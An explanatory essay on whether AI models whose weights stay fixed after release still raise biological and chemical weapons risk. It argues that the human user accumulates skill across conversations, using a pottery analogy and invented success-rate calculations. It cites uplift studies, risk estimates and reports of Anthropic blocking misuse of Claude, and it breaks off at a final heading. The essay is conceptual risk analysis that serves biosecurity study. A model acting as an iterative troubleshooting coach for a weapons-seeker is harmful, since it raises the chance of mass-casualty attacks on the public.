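# When the AI adviser cannot learn but the weapons-seeker can

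## Fixed models, memory and laboratory skill

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do nearly all of their learning before the public uses them. Once a company releases a model, the numbers that determine its responses stay fixed. Suppose someone takes up pottery in January and asks such a model for advice most evenings. By July, after spoiling some sixty bowls, the potter can make a good one, but the model is the same as it was in January.

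If the person does the learning and the model only supplies knowledge, there seems to be less reason to think, as some people do, that today's models pose limited danger because they cannot learn. This matters most when the person wants a biological or chemical weapon, because few things that one person could make would do more harm. Judging the danger requires knowing where learning can build up when a person and a model work together, and explaining that takes some terms from machine learning and the study of skill.

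### Weights, training and use

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of weights. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and even a specialist would struggle to tell from such figures what the model can do.

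Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts the weights very slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of this practice at prediction. The potter's model holds its information about kiln temperatures somewhere in the same weights as its French grammar, without anyone having deliberately put it there.

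Use is a separate phase. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, divides the life of a model into training, which encodes information in the weights, and execution, when the model meets new input. During execution the program takes the text in front of it, computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This arithmetic uses the weights at every step and alters none of them. If θ stands for the weights and *c* for the text in front of the model, each reply is a random draw from a probability distribution

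p(reply | θ, *c*)

and over the potter's six months θ does not move. If the answers in July are better than those in January, the improvement must come from *c*, or from luck in the draw. A model of this kind, whose weights do not change while people use it, is a fixed model.

The potter may switch to a newer model in April, and the company may have trained that model partly on old conversations. But the newer model is a replacement the company chose to make, and it is as fixed as the old one. For this reason, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, leaves new releases out of its account of systems that learn in use. It also leaves out one-off fine-tuning, in which a user gives a finished model some further training on chosen examples.

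Some models do change after release. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, updates one of its models several times a day. But as of December 2025, he knew of no general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models after release as "largely static". However, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own, and the best edit raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

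### The context window

The *c* in the formula is the content of the context window, the text and images that a model can take into account at one time. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory" and gives its size for the company's current models as up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A single request can include as many as 600 images or PDF pages. Everything in the conversation takes up room, including the model's own earlier replies and the instructions that the company inserts before the user's first message. Accuracy falls as the window fills, so a bigger window is not necessarily better.

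Each time the potter sends a message, the software sends the whole conversation along with it, so the model receives "it cracked again" together with the earlier messages about the first crack. This makes the chat feel like a talk with someone who remembers its beginning. If the potter opens a new conversation and types the same three words, the model has nothing to connect them to, because the earlier exchange affected replies only while it was in the context window and did not change the model's weights.

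A model can still adapt to material in its context window during a conversation, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Suppose the potter pastes in a log of twelve bowls, giving the thickness of each base, the number of days the bowl dried and whether it cracked. A capable model can infer that thick bases cracked unless they dried for more than a week, and apply that rule to the thirteenth bowl, even though no training text contained this rule about the potter's clay and damp garage.

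Adapting to what is in the context is real adaptation, but by itself it is short-lived. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) says that existing models cannot move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters, or weights.

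The usual remedy is to save notes outside the model. Assistant memory is a product feature that stores information from past conversations and feeds it into later ones. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the software saves a note of it. On Thursday, when the user starts a new conversation, the software adds the note to the context window before the user's first message. The model's weights are the same on both days. Products differ in what they save and how reliably they retrieve it, and a person can get much the same effect without the feature by keeping notes in a file and pasting them into a new conversation.

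Project memory is the record of what someone has tried, what happened and what they decided, wherever they keep it. It is separate from assistant memory. The potter's project memory might be a spreadsheet or a paper notebook that no software reads. The assistant's memory may include the potter's preference for centimetres over inches but nothing about bowl forty.

### What counts as continual learning

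Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without forgetting what was known before. The idea has three parts, and a system is good at continual learning to the extent that:

1. use keeps changing it, and the changes last;
2. it gains useful knowledge and abilities from those changes efficiently, which is to say from little experience;
3. it does not lose its existing abilities along the way.

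How long a change has to last depends on the job. If a context window could hold the potter's six months, what the model learned there would last long enough for the bowls, even if the conversation were deleted in August. People learn efficiently. Most beginners learn to dry their pots properly after one bursts in the kiln, and a method that needed ten thousand burst pots to learn the same thing would be no help to anyone with a single kiln.

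Forgetting is the main reason companies have not left training switched on. According to Behrouz and Mirrokni, continually updating a model's weights with new data often leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. The same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that improves advice on glazes can spoil something unrelated. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models may suffer from this more than smaller ones. Catastrophic forgetting overwrites abilities the model used to have, unlike starting a new conversation, which returns the model to its original state with every ability intact. People also lose skills, such as playing a musical instrument, after years without practice.

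All three parts come in degrees, so continual learning is better thought of as a spectrum. The notes files that coding assistants already use are toward the weak end. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads files of standing instructions in a project's code, so a lesson added to one today will shape its work next week. This is an early form of continual learning when the tool writes down the lesson itself. It still counts, but for less, if a person has to notice the lesson and write it down, because human attention is slow and limited.

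Wilf-Townsend reserves the term "continual learning" for models that update their encoded information in use, while Pacchiardi and colleagues define it more broadly. They describe a system by a state *z*, which can include past messages, saved notes and weights, and ask which parts of *z* change with experience. They distinguish frozen systems, in which nothing changes even between messages, from systems that learn within a session, through an external store that persists between sessions, or through changes to their own parameters. A system built on a fixed model can learn in either of the first two ways. The statement that today's models do not learn continually is therefore correct about the weights of nearly all of them, but too strong about an assistant with a notes file. Anyone who bases a conclusion about safety on that statement needs to be clear whether they mean the weights or the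 whole assistant.

### Skill, novices and uplift

On the human side, the important distinction is between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be passed on in words or pictures, while tacit knowledge is skill and judgement gained by practice that is hard or impossible to put into words. Pottery requires both. The firing temperature for a clay is explicit, and a beginner who reads it off the packet knows it as fully as a master does. Centring, which means pressing a spinning lump of clay until it spins without wobbling, is largely tacit. Every manual describes how to do it, with braced elbows, steady pressure and wet hands, but beginners who understand the description still fail at first. After some weeks of practice they succeed, and most of them cannot say what they now do differently. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued over how much of laboratory science depends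 on tacit knowledge.

Some knowledge seems tacit only because nobody has written it down. A pottery teacher's trick for drying handles may never have appeared in print, even though it could be explained in a sentence. A model can pass on a trick like that if it was in the training text, and photographs let the potter ask about more, but neither helps much with the feel of the clay.

A novice is a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, whatever their general education. A physicist who has read widely in biology but never worked at a bench is a novice. Researchers do not all use the word this way, which makes their results harder to compare. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classed all 57 participants as biology novices from their self-reported backgrounds, though 47 had training in science or engineering and could program in Python. Its tasks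 were written questions and computer work, which require no manual laboratory skill.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other resources available. In a group of forty beginners at pottery, for example, twenty might have a model to consult and twenty only books and videos. If twelve of the first group and nine of the second make a sound bowl, the success rates are 60% and 45%. The uplift is 15 percentage points, not 60, because nine in twenty would have succeeded without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the same kind of comparison by randomly assigning novices to use either language models or the internet in the laboratory. Without a comparison group, a novice's success with a model doesn't show that the model helped.

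### Where learning can be stored

When a person works with a model for months, what they learn can end up in five places.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | In the potter's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | What training put there | Until the company changes or replaces the model | General information about clay, glazes and kilns |
| The context window | The current conversation, with its documents and pictures | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the window | Tonight's photograph of a cracked base, and the replies about it |
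| Stored notes | Words and pictures that the person or the software saves | As long as somebody keeps them | The log of sixty bowls |
| The person's mind | Facts, plans and judgement | Months or years, with some fading | A sense of when a bowl is dry enough to fire |
| The person's hands | Practised movement and touch | Years, with some rust | Centring |

Distinguishing mental from manual skill is useful because a person can understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to carry it out. The distinction is rough, since both skills depend on the same nervous system and judgement by eye is often as tacit as touch.

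With a fixed model, the potter's work adds nothing to the weights, but it can add to all the other places where knowledge is held. What the potter learns also has to move between those places, and some of it can be lost at each step. A fault that begins at the wheel enters the context window only after the potter notices it and describes or photographs it. The model can then combine that information with what training left in the weights. Once the potter has read the reply, turning it into skill in the hands takes another evening at the wheel, and usually several. If the potter never noticed a wobble, the question won't mention it, and the model's answer will be about some other fault.

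## The argument that a model which cannot learn is of limited danger

The idea that a fixed model can do only limited harm draws on a complaint about how useful such models are at work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools out of language models to help him produce it. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him a passage at a time. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave their work five out of ten. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do more or less all the mental work that people do.)

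Patel found five out of ten impressive for a machine, but the score didn't rise with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work, and less because of their raw intelligence. If a model keeps making the same mistake, its user can do little except reword the instructions.

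### Patel's saxophone students

Patel compares using a fixed model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In Patel's comparison, a student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel says nobody will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Each student stands for a new conversation with the model, and the notes stand for whatever text the user gives it.

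Patel grants that models improve within a conversation. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph are better. By the end of the session, the model has lost that grasp of his style. Software that condenses a long conversation into a summary saves some of it, but Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to fail more often outside programming, where less of the important information is text.

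Patel's follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the difficulty. The slides' appearance depends on how one laboratory prepares them, and it isn't worth building a training programme for every small judgement in every workplace when a person can learn each one from a little feedback.

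Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the saxophone analogy in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He points out that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, that the model can look up far more, and that it can write itself tools. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as they like, rather than a new one each time. To convey Patel's style, Mowshowitz would give the model past examples at the start of each session. He would protect a hard-won improvement in a program the way human programmers do, with a comment explaining why it is there.

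These remedies are sensible when someone can write the lesson down, but weaker when nobody can. Mowshowitz's own solution for the saxophone is to program a robot to play it, which isn't the same as teaching the model. Repeating the attempt also has a limit, because a potter can ask the same model the same question twenty times but has only one bowl, and asking again won't repair a crack in it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks the gap between people and models is one of degree. People on the job notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and in principle a training process could do the same for a model. Models currently judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. Patel himself expects the limitation to go away, so his argument offers only temporary reassurance. In June 2025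 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any office work. In December he predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

### Byrnes and the missing mathematics

Patel argues that models learn poorly from notes. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the stronger claim that notes cannot be enough for some kinds of learning, because a model's understanding has to be in its weights.

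Byrnes starts from programs that do learn. A deep Q-network learned Atari games in 2013 by trial and error, and AlphaZero mastered board games in 2017 by playing against itself. Both began with random weights and changed them over an enormous number of moves until they played at expert level, without copying an expert. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean building new knowledge on top of earlier new knowledge. He thinks people who discuss it in language models often mean something much smaller, keeping track of information, and so they propose longer context windows and better notes. He says that no system of notebooks would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert they might become, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5.

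Byrnes's thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers). Engineers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a body of text, then train a language model from scratch on what remains. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

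A textbook explains eigenvectors using other unfamiliar ideas, such as matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who has not yet grasped what a matrix is. A reader therefore has to learn these ideas in order. A language model produces each word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If understanding eigenvectors takes more sequential steps than there are layers, the model cannot do it in a single pass. It starts the next word at the first layer with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before.

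A human student would also be lost on the first day. But reading changes her, and after some weeks a sentence that once meant nothing to her begins to make sense and helps her understand the next one. She may keep notes, but Byrnes thinks they are incidental. If she could send them back in time to her first day, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to use them.

In terms of the earlier formula, Byrnes claims that if the weights θ contain no linear algebra, no text *c*, however long or well written, would let the model do original work in the subject.

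The main reply in the comments on his post was that models can write out their reasoning. The last layer selects a word, which goes back in at the first layer on the next pass, so each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* words can therefore carry out up to *L* × *T* steps in sequence, while a single pass allows only *L*. Once the model had worked out roughly what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to how it reads, and its early layers could quickly take in the idea on later passes. Further training could reward a model for writing such explanations, and for noticing when one has not helped and trying another.

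Byrnes answered that the textbooks are already full of explanations and that the model's own notes just add pages, so the model still has to make sense of all the pages in one pass each time it picks a word. Another commenter noted that whatever a pass works out can get back to the first layer only through the one word it picks.

The disagreement is about whether any text could teach such a model what it needs to know within a single pass, and whether the model could write that text itself. The commenter who defended written reasoning agreed that Byrnes would be right if there were no such text, and that today's models are bad at this sort of learning. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes points to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with large private programs unlike anything on the internet. Both facts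 fit his view, but they fit equally well with the milder view that models can learn new ideas from context, though slowly and clumsily.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument may have little bearing on a project that uses established science. The thought experiment removes a subject on which real models have trained extensively, and he accepts that models have a decent understanding of nearly everything people have written down. He even thinks that someone who had read as much code as a model has could do a skilled programmer's eight-hour task without learning anything new. A potter needs to know why this bowl cracked in this garage, and to improve with the next one, neither of which requires the model to found a new science of clay. Patel's more modest complaint, about small lessons that never make it into the notes, applies here instead.

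### From a limit on learning to a claim about safety

Neither Patel nor Byrnes concludes that today's models are safe. Patel says in the same essay that it makes sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, meaning an AI far more capable than people that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Byrnes tells readers not to conclude from his post that language models are stupid or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He also expects somebody to invent full continual learning sooner or later, with a program that actually changes its weights.

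*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a paper by Lu and colleagues that appeared in August 2024, had earlier drawn a conclusion about safety from a claim about learning. Researchers had noticed that large models could do things that smaller ones could not and that nobody had trained them to do, which they called emergent abilities. If such abilities could appear without warning, a still larger model might turn out to be able to plan or do something hazardous.

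Lu and colleagues had a less alarming explanation, which Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) recount in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. Models trained only to predict text failed at the test tasks unless the prompt included worked examples, while models also trained to follow instructions succeeded without them. But over some 1,000 experiments, the tasks that the instruction-trained models could do overlapped substantially with those that the text-prediction models could do when given examples. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that both kinds of model relied on in-context learning and that no new ability had emerged.

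The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announced the paper, opened by saying that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. It described them as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", but also said that people can still misuse the technology. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the paper, mentioned fake news and fraud, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all. New Atlas (2024), a technology news site, ended its report on the study by saying that the people behind the computers were the ones to worry about.

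The conclusion depends on a qualification: according to the announcement, models cannot master new skills *without explicit instruction*. Tayyar Madabushi was addressing the fear that a model will do something nobody asked for. The finding is somewhat reassuring about that, but much less so about what a model could do when someone is instructing it.

The announcement also predicted that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", which was wrong on any everyday meaning of complex reasoning. Ten months later, Patel read the written-out working of o3 and Gemini 2.5, models from OpenAI and Google that reason at length before they answer. He saw them break problems into parts, react to their own ideas and abandon unproductive ones, and he concluded that they were actually reasoning. Later models are stronger still.

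Bonial and colleagues, who include Tayyar Madabushi, still deny that language models do advanced reasoning, but they define it quite narrowly. They distinguish understanding an idea from applying it to a case where nobody has pointed out the relevant pattern. A student who can pick out verbs in their own language understands what a verb is, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language is applying the idea. They argue that models can do the first but not the second. As evidence, they cite a test of spotting social blunders in short stories, on which children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82 and the best models 0.4. They also cite a finding that models do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in the familiar base 10.

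The score of 0.4 comes from a pair of Flan-T5 models that date from 2022, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Bonial and colleagues also exclude systems that use tools or act as agents, because added memory and feedback can change what a model can do. Many of the assistants people now use are systems of this kind. The researchers also say that when a user gives a model worked examples, the human rather than the model does the applying, by choosing examples that show the pattern.

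Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, drew a more cautious conclusion from a longer list of limits. It judged that AI companies were not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The weaknesses it listed included continual learning, long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. It left open the possibility that the danger would come later, but said there was plenty of time to prepare. The commentary appeared in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, and relied partly on signs that progress had stalled, which models released since have contradicted. Because the inability to learn was only one of the weaknesses listed,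 it is hard to say how much of the reassurance depended on it.

Most other people who dwell on continual learning are talking about capability or about how soon AGI will arrive:

- *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, from May 2026, reports a growing sense that this is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI.
- The essay *Continual Learning* takes a recent definition of AGI, checks current systems against it and finds no progress at all on storing long-term memories. It concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.
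- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the gap was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful that it would close.

None of them offers the gap as a reason to worry less about misuse. Some researchers do see safety benefits in fixed weights, such as easier testing, but a model that is easier to test may still be able to do a great deal of harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a test of a fixed model remains valid until the next update, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many alignment methods assume a single static model.

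### The argument premise by premise

None of these writers argues that a fixed model is safe in the hands of someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon. To get that conclusion, one has to take Patel's account of what models lack, add the step from learning to safety that Lu and colleagues took, and apply the result to a case that neither had in mind. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

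1. Making such a weapon is a long project that nobody can complete from written instructions alone. It involves trying, failing, working out why and doing better.
2. The project can therefore succeed only if something involved in it learns along the way.
3. A fixed model does not learn along the way, because its weights don't change and notes are a poor substitute.
4. Nothing else involved in the project learns.
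5. So the project will fail, and access to a fixed model adds little danger.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first three are at least plausible. The first premise applies to this kind of weapon but not to every harm. Fraud and fake news don't require months of practice, which may be why Lu and colleagues could warn about them without contradicting themselves. The third premise is less certain for an assistant with stored notes than for the model's weights alone.

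Premise 4 usually goes unstated. Without it, the first three premises show only that a model could not complete the project by itself. The second premise requires *at least one* participant to learn, and the third rules out only the model, leaving open whether the other participants can learn.

Premise 4 understandably went unnoticed. Patel asked whether a model could replace his editor, and Lu and colleagues asked whether a model might do something dangerous of its own accord. In both cases the model works without a person, so there is nobody else to do the learning and the premise is true by assumption. If a person carries out the project and consults the model, the premise is false because that person can learn.

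A defender of the argument could replace premise 4 with a weaker claim, for instance that a novice learns too slowly to succeed, or that a model can't help with what a novice most needs to learn. Either might be true, but these are claims about people and laboratories, and facts about a model's weights can't establish them. The failure of premise 4 also doesn't prove that fixed models are dangerous, since the novice might have learned just as much without one.

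## The reply that the human does the learning

A person who uses a chatbot for a long project carries what they learn from one conversation to the next, even if the model starts afresh each time. The potter made all sixty bowls, and by the fortieth had habits and suspicions that came from making the first thirty-nine. Someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would learn from their earlier attempts in the same way.

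This reply answers the argument from fixed weights. But the model adds danger only if its advice teaches the person faster than books, videos and search engines do, or gets them past a failure that would otherwise have made them give up.

Nobody seems to have published the reply in full, so this version is a reconstruction, though several writers have supplied parts of it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes contrasted the fixed model with the human student, but he didn't consider the two working together. The overview of *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* mentions misuse, but the worry there is that a model that learns might pick up hazardous material after release, even if the company left it out of the training data.

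Brent and McKelvey (2025) come closer to supporting this reply. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research institute RAND, they argue that models can already guide motivated users and that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. One of their cases, a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry for an explosive, shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work. But he did it before chatbots existed, so his case is not evidence that models help people do such work. Their evidence for that comes from conversations with three models from 2024, which show what a user could find out but not whether the user could then carry out the work.

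*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes an "AI Lab Coach", a future system that teaches specialised skills and helps when experiments go wrong. The name suits the adviser's role because the person being coached still does the lab work.

### One student, many teachers

In Patel's saxophone lesson, a new student makes each attempt with only notes on the earlier failures. When a person consults a fixed model, the student stays and the teacher is replaced each time. The student practises every day and writes each evening to a different teacher about what went wrong. Each teacher knows a great deal about saxophones but has never heard of her. Some of the advice is useless or repeats what she tried last week, but now and then a teacher explains why her high notes squeak, and the next day they squeak less. After a year she can play, perhaps not very well,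 even though no teacher has learned anything from her.

This student reads the letters and then plays, and she keeps what she learns from playing. A note that meant little to her as a beginner may help her in March, because by then she has made the mistake it describes.

She would still do better with ordinary lessons. A teacher in the room can hear faults that she can't, move her elbow, and remember the correction next week, whereas one who answers letters knows only what she thought to write. People are also slow to train even under the best conditions. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz remarks that in many jobs a new employee isn't profitable for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four more of residency. A weapon-seeker who could learn everything in eight years might run out of money, lose interest or be arrested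 well before then.

### The cycle of attempt and advice

A person working beside a fixed model goes round the same few steps again and again:

1. The potter makes an attempt, which means shaping, drying and firing a bowl.
2. The potter looks at the result and finds a crack across the base.
3. The potter reports the crack to the model, with a photograph and an account of how the work went.
4. The model's reply suggests a likely cause and something to change.
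5. The potter decides whether to believe it, and makes another bowl.

The person has to provide the time and materials, do the physical work, observe the results, and remember what happened in earlier rounds. The person also has to judge the advice, which is difficult for a beginner who went to the model because they lacked that judgement. The model has to provide relevant knowledge and apply it to the specific case, which it can't do if safeguards stop it from answering.

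Most of what a model can supply is other people's experience. According to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, human researchers improve by doing every step of the work, by learning from their own successes and failures, and by taking advice based on other people's. A fixed model has no failures of its own to learn from in the potter's garage, but its training text describes many bowls that other potters cracked. Harvard's Belfer Center lists searching the literature, reasoning through protocols and troubleshooting among the tasks models can help with, and considers the resulting drop in barriers the most immediate misuse risk.

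A good mentor does more than answer questions. According to *Might LLMs enable terrorists to build biological weapons?*, an explainer for general readers, a mentor must also work out what the learner does and doesn't know, find the biggest obstacle and redirect the learner's effort towards it. If the potter asks about glazes for a month when the problem is in the base, the month is wasted even if the answers are good. The explainer concluded that models as of 2025 lacked these skills and so were unlikely to be helpful enough for such a plot. That conclusion is now old, and developers have since become more worried about their own models.

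OpenAI's o3 did better than about 95% of the experts who took a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). But virologists wrote the questions and chose which details of each failed experiment to include, whereas a beginner reporting a failure has to choose those details alone.

A fixed model's answers can also get better over the months. In January the potter writes that the bowl broke. By May the potter knows to mention the thickness of the base, the direction of the crack and whether it appeared before or after firing, and the same model gives a more useful reply. In the earlier notation, *c* improves as the potter learns what to report, while θ stays the same.

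The reply holds only while a person makes the attempts. AI Frontiers distinguishes a model that gives instructions, which the user must interpret and carry out, from an agent that performs steps for the user. Agents would make misuse easier because the user would have less to do. But the person would no longer get practice at any step an agent took over, so it would matter again whether the agent could learn from its mistakes.

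### Ten possible causes of a cracked bowl

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how memory and advice each help, and how they can fail. The potter's bowls keep cracking. There are ten equally likely causes, and exactly one is to blame. The potter corrects one possible cause with each new bowl, and the bowl survives if it was the right one.

A potter who remembered nothing would pick one of the ten at random every time, including causes that earlier bowls had ruled out. Every bowl would have a one-in-ten chance, so success would take ten bowls on average. A potter who remembers never tests the same cause twice. The right cause is equally likely to come up first, second or tenth, which gives an average of

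(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 bowls.

Now give the potter who remembers a model whose first suggestion is right half the time. If the suggestion is right, one bowl is enough. If it is wrong, the potter has used up one bowl and has nine causes left, which take five more on average, making six in all. The overall average is

½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5 bowls.

If the first suggestion is right with probability *p*, the average is 6 − 5*p*. At *p* = 0.1 the model is no better than a guess and the average goes back to 5.5. A model that was right less often would be worse than guessing.

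The averages are for a potter who keeps making bowls until one survives. People often stop sooner, so the table also gives the chance of success within four bowls.

| Who makes the bowls | Average number of bowls | Chance of success within four |
|---|---|---|
| A potter who remembers nothing | 10 | 34% |
| A potter who remembers | 5.5 | 40% |
| A potter who remembers and takes the model's first suggestion | 3.5 | 67% |

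For a potter who can attempt four bowls, the uplift is 27 percentage points, from 40% to 67%. The model can provide this uplift with no memory of the earlier bowls, as long as the potter remembers them.

If every later suggestion also had an even chance of being right, the average would drop to about two bowls, but that is unlikely unless somebody tells the model what has already failed. Given the same description of the same crack, a fixed model will tend to produce the same diagnosis, right or wrong. A potter who kept no record and had forgotten the earlier bowls could follow the same bad suggestion repeatedly. At worst, only the half of the faults fixed with the first bowl would ever be fixed.

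So far the example has assumed that the potter carries out every correction perfectly, which beginners don't. If clumsy work makes the right correction fail half the time, and the potter crosses off anything that fails, then half the time the potter will rule out the true cause for good and spend the remaining bowls on causes that aren't to blame. The potter never solves half of the faults, with or without the model, because good advice brings up the true cause sooner but doesn't make the potter any better at testing it. The chance of success within four bowls falls to 20% alone and 33% with the model, so clumsiness also halves the uplift.

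A sensible adviser might tell the potter to test each possible cause twice before ruling it out. That would leave only a quarter of the faults unsolved, but each fault could take up to twenty bowls. In a real project, the search may be harder because a crack has two causes at once, or much easier because the crack's shape immediately rules out six causes for anyone who knows how to read it.

### Novices and people with some training

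Since clumsiness takes away so much of the benefit, we would expect a model to help people more if they already have some skill. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made that case in a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Moulange and his colleagues had compared five types of actor: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of capability. They concluded that the uplift goes to those roughly in the middle. He said researchers had found little uplift in novices but were finding it in people such as PhD students, who can't already do everything but aren't so unskilled that they would fail even with help.

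Moulange's evidence on trained people came from Anthropic's tests of biologists with PhDs on weapons-relevant tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift and Claude Opus 4 a meaningful amount. With Claude Opus 4.5, they came close to a limit Anthropic had set in advance. He thinks the field has concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. His example of a highly capable individual was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US biodefence laboratory and the alleged sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, though nobody has proved it conclusively.

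Wiblin suggested, after what he described as a minute's thought, that the chance of success follows an S-curve as expertise increases, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Added expertise helps people on the steep part most, and where that part lies depends on the task. For the hardest science, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to success for advice to matter, while for a much simpler attack novices might gain most.

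The pottery example follows the same pattern if a project has three faults in a row and the potter has four bowls for each. The model raises the clumsy beginner's chance of getting through all three from 0.8% to 3.7%, and raises the chance for a potter with reliable hands from 6% to 30%. A master whose own first guess is right nine times in ten already succeeds 81% of the time, and has little to gain from a model that is right half the time.

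The beginner's chance and the competent potter's chance grow by the same factor, between four and five. The beginner gains far fewer percentage points, but there are far more beginners. Righetti's estimates show how much this could matter. He guessed what share of people could make a virus in a laboratory with and without a hypothetical AI system that worked well as a laboratory coach. Among about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share rises from 20% to 40%, which adds about 30,000 capable people. Among 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, it rises from 1% to 11%, which adds 2 million. Among 200 million others, it rises from 0.1% to 1%, which adds 1.8 million.

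The ten-point rise in the graduates' share is an assumption of the exercise, not a finding, because Righetti defined the coach as a system that would produce it. He also thought that fewer than one person in a million would try in a given year. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could also help plan an attack and nobody took further precautions. His range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

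In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. This is the company's own account, and the work may have had another purpose. Still, a trained scientist with a laboratory needs much less from a model than a novice does, so the reply is stronger for such a person.

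### How developers rate their own models

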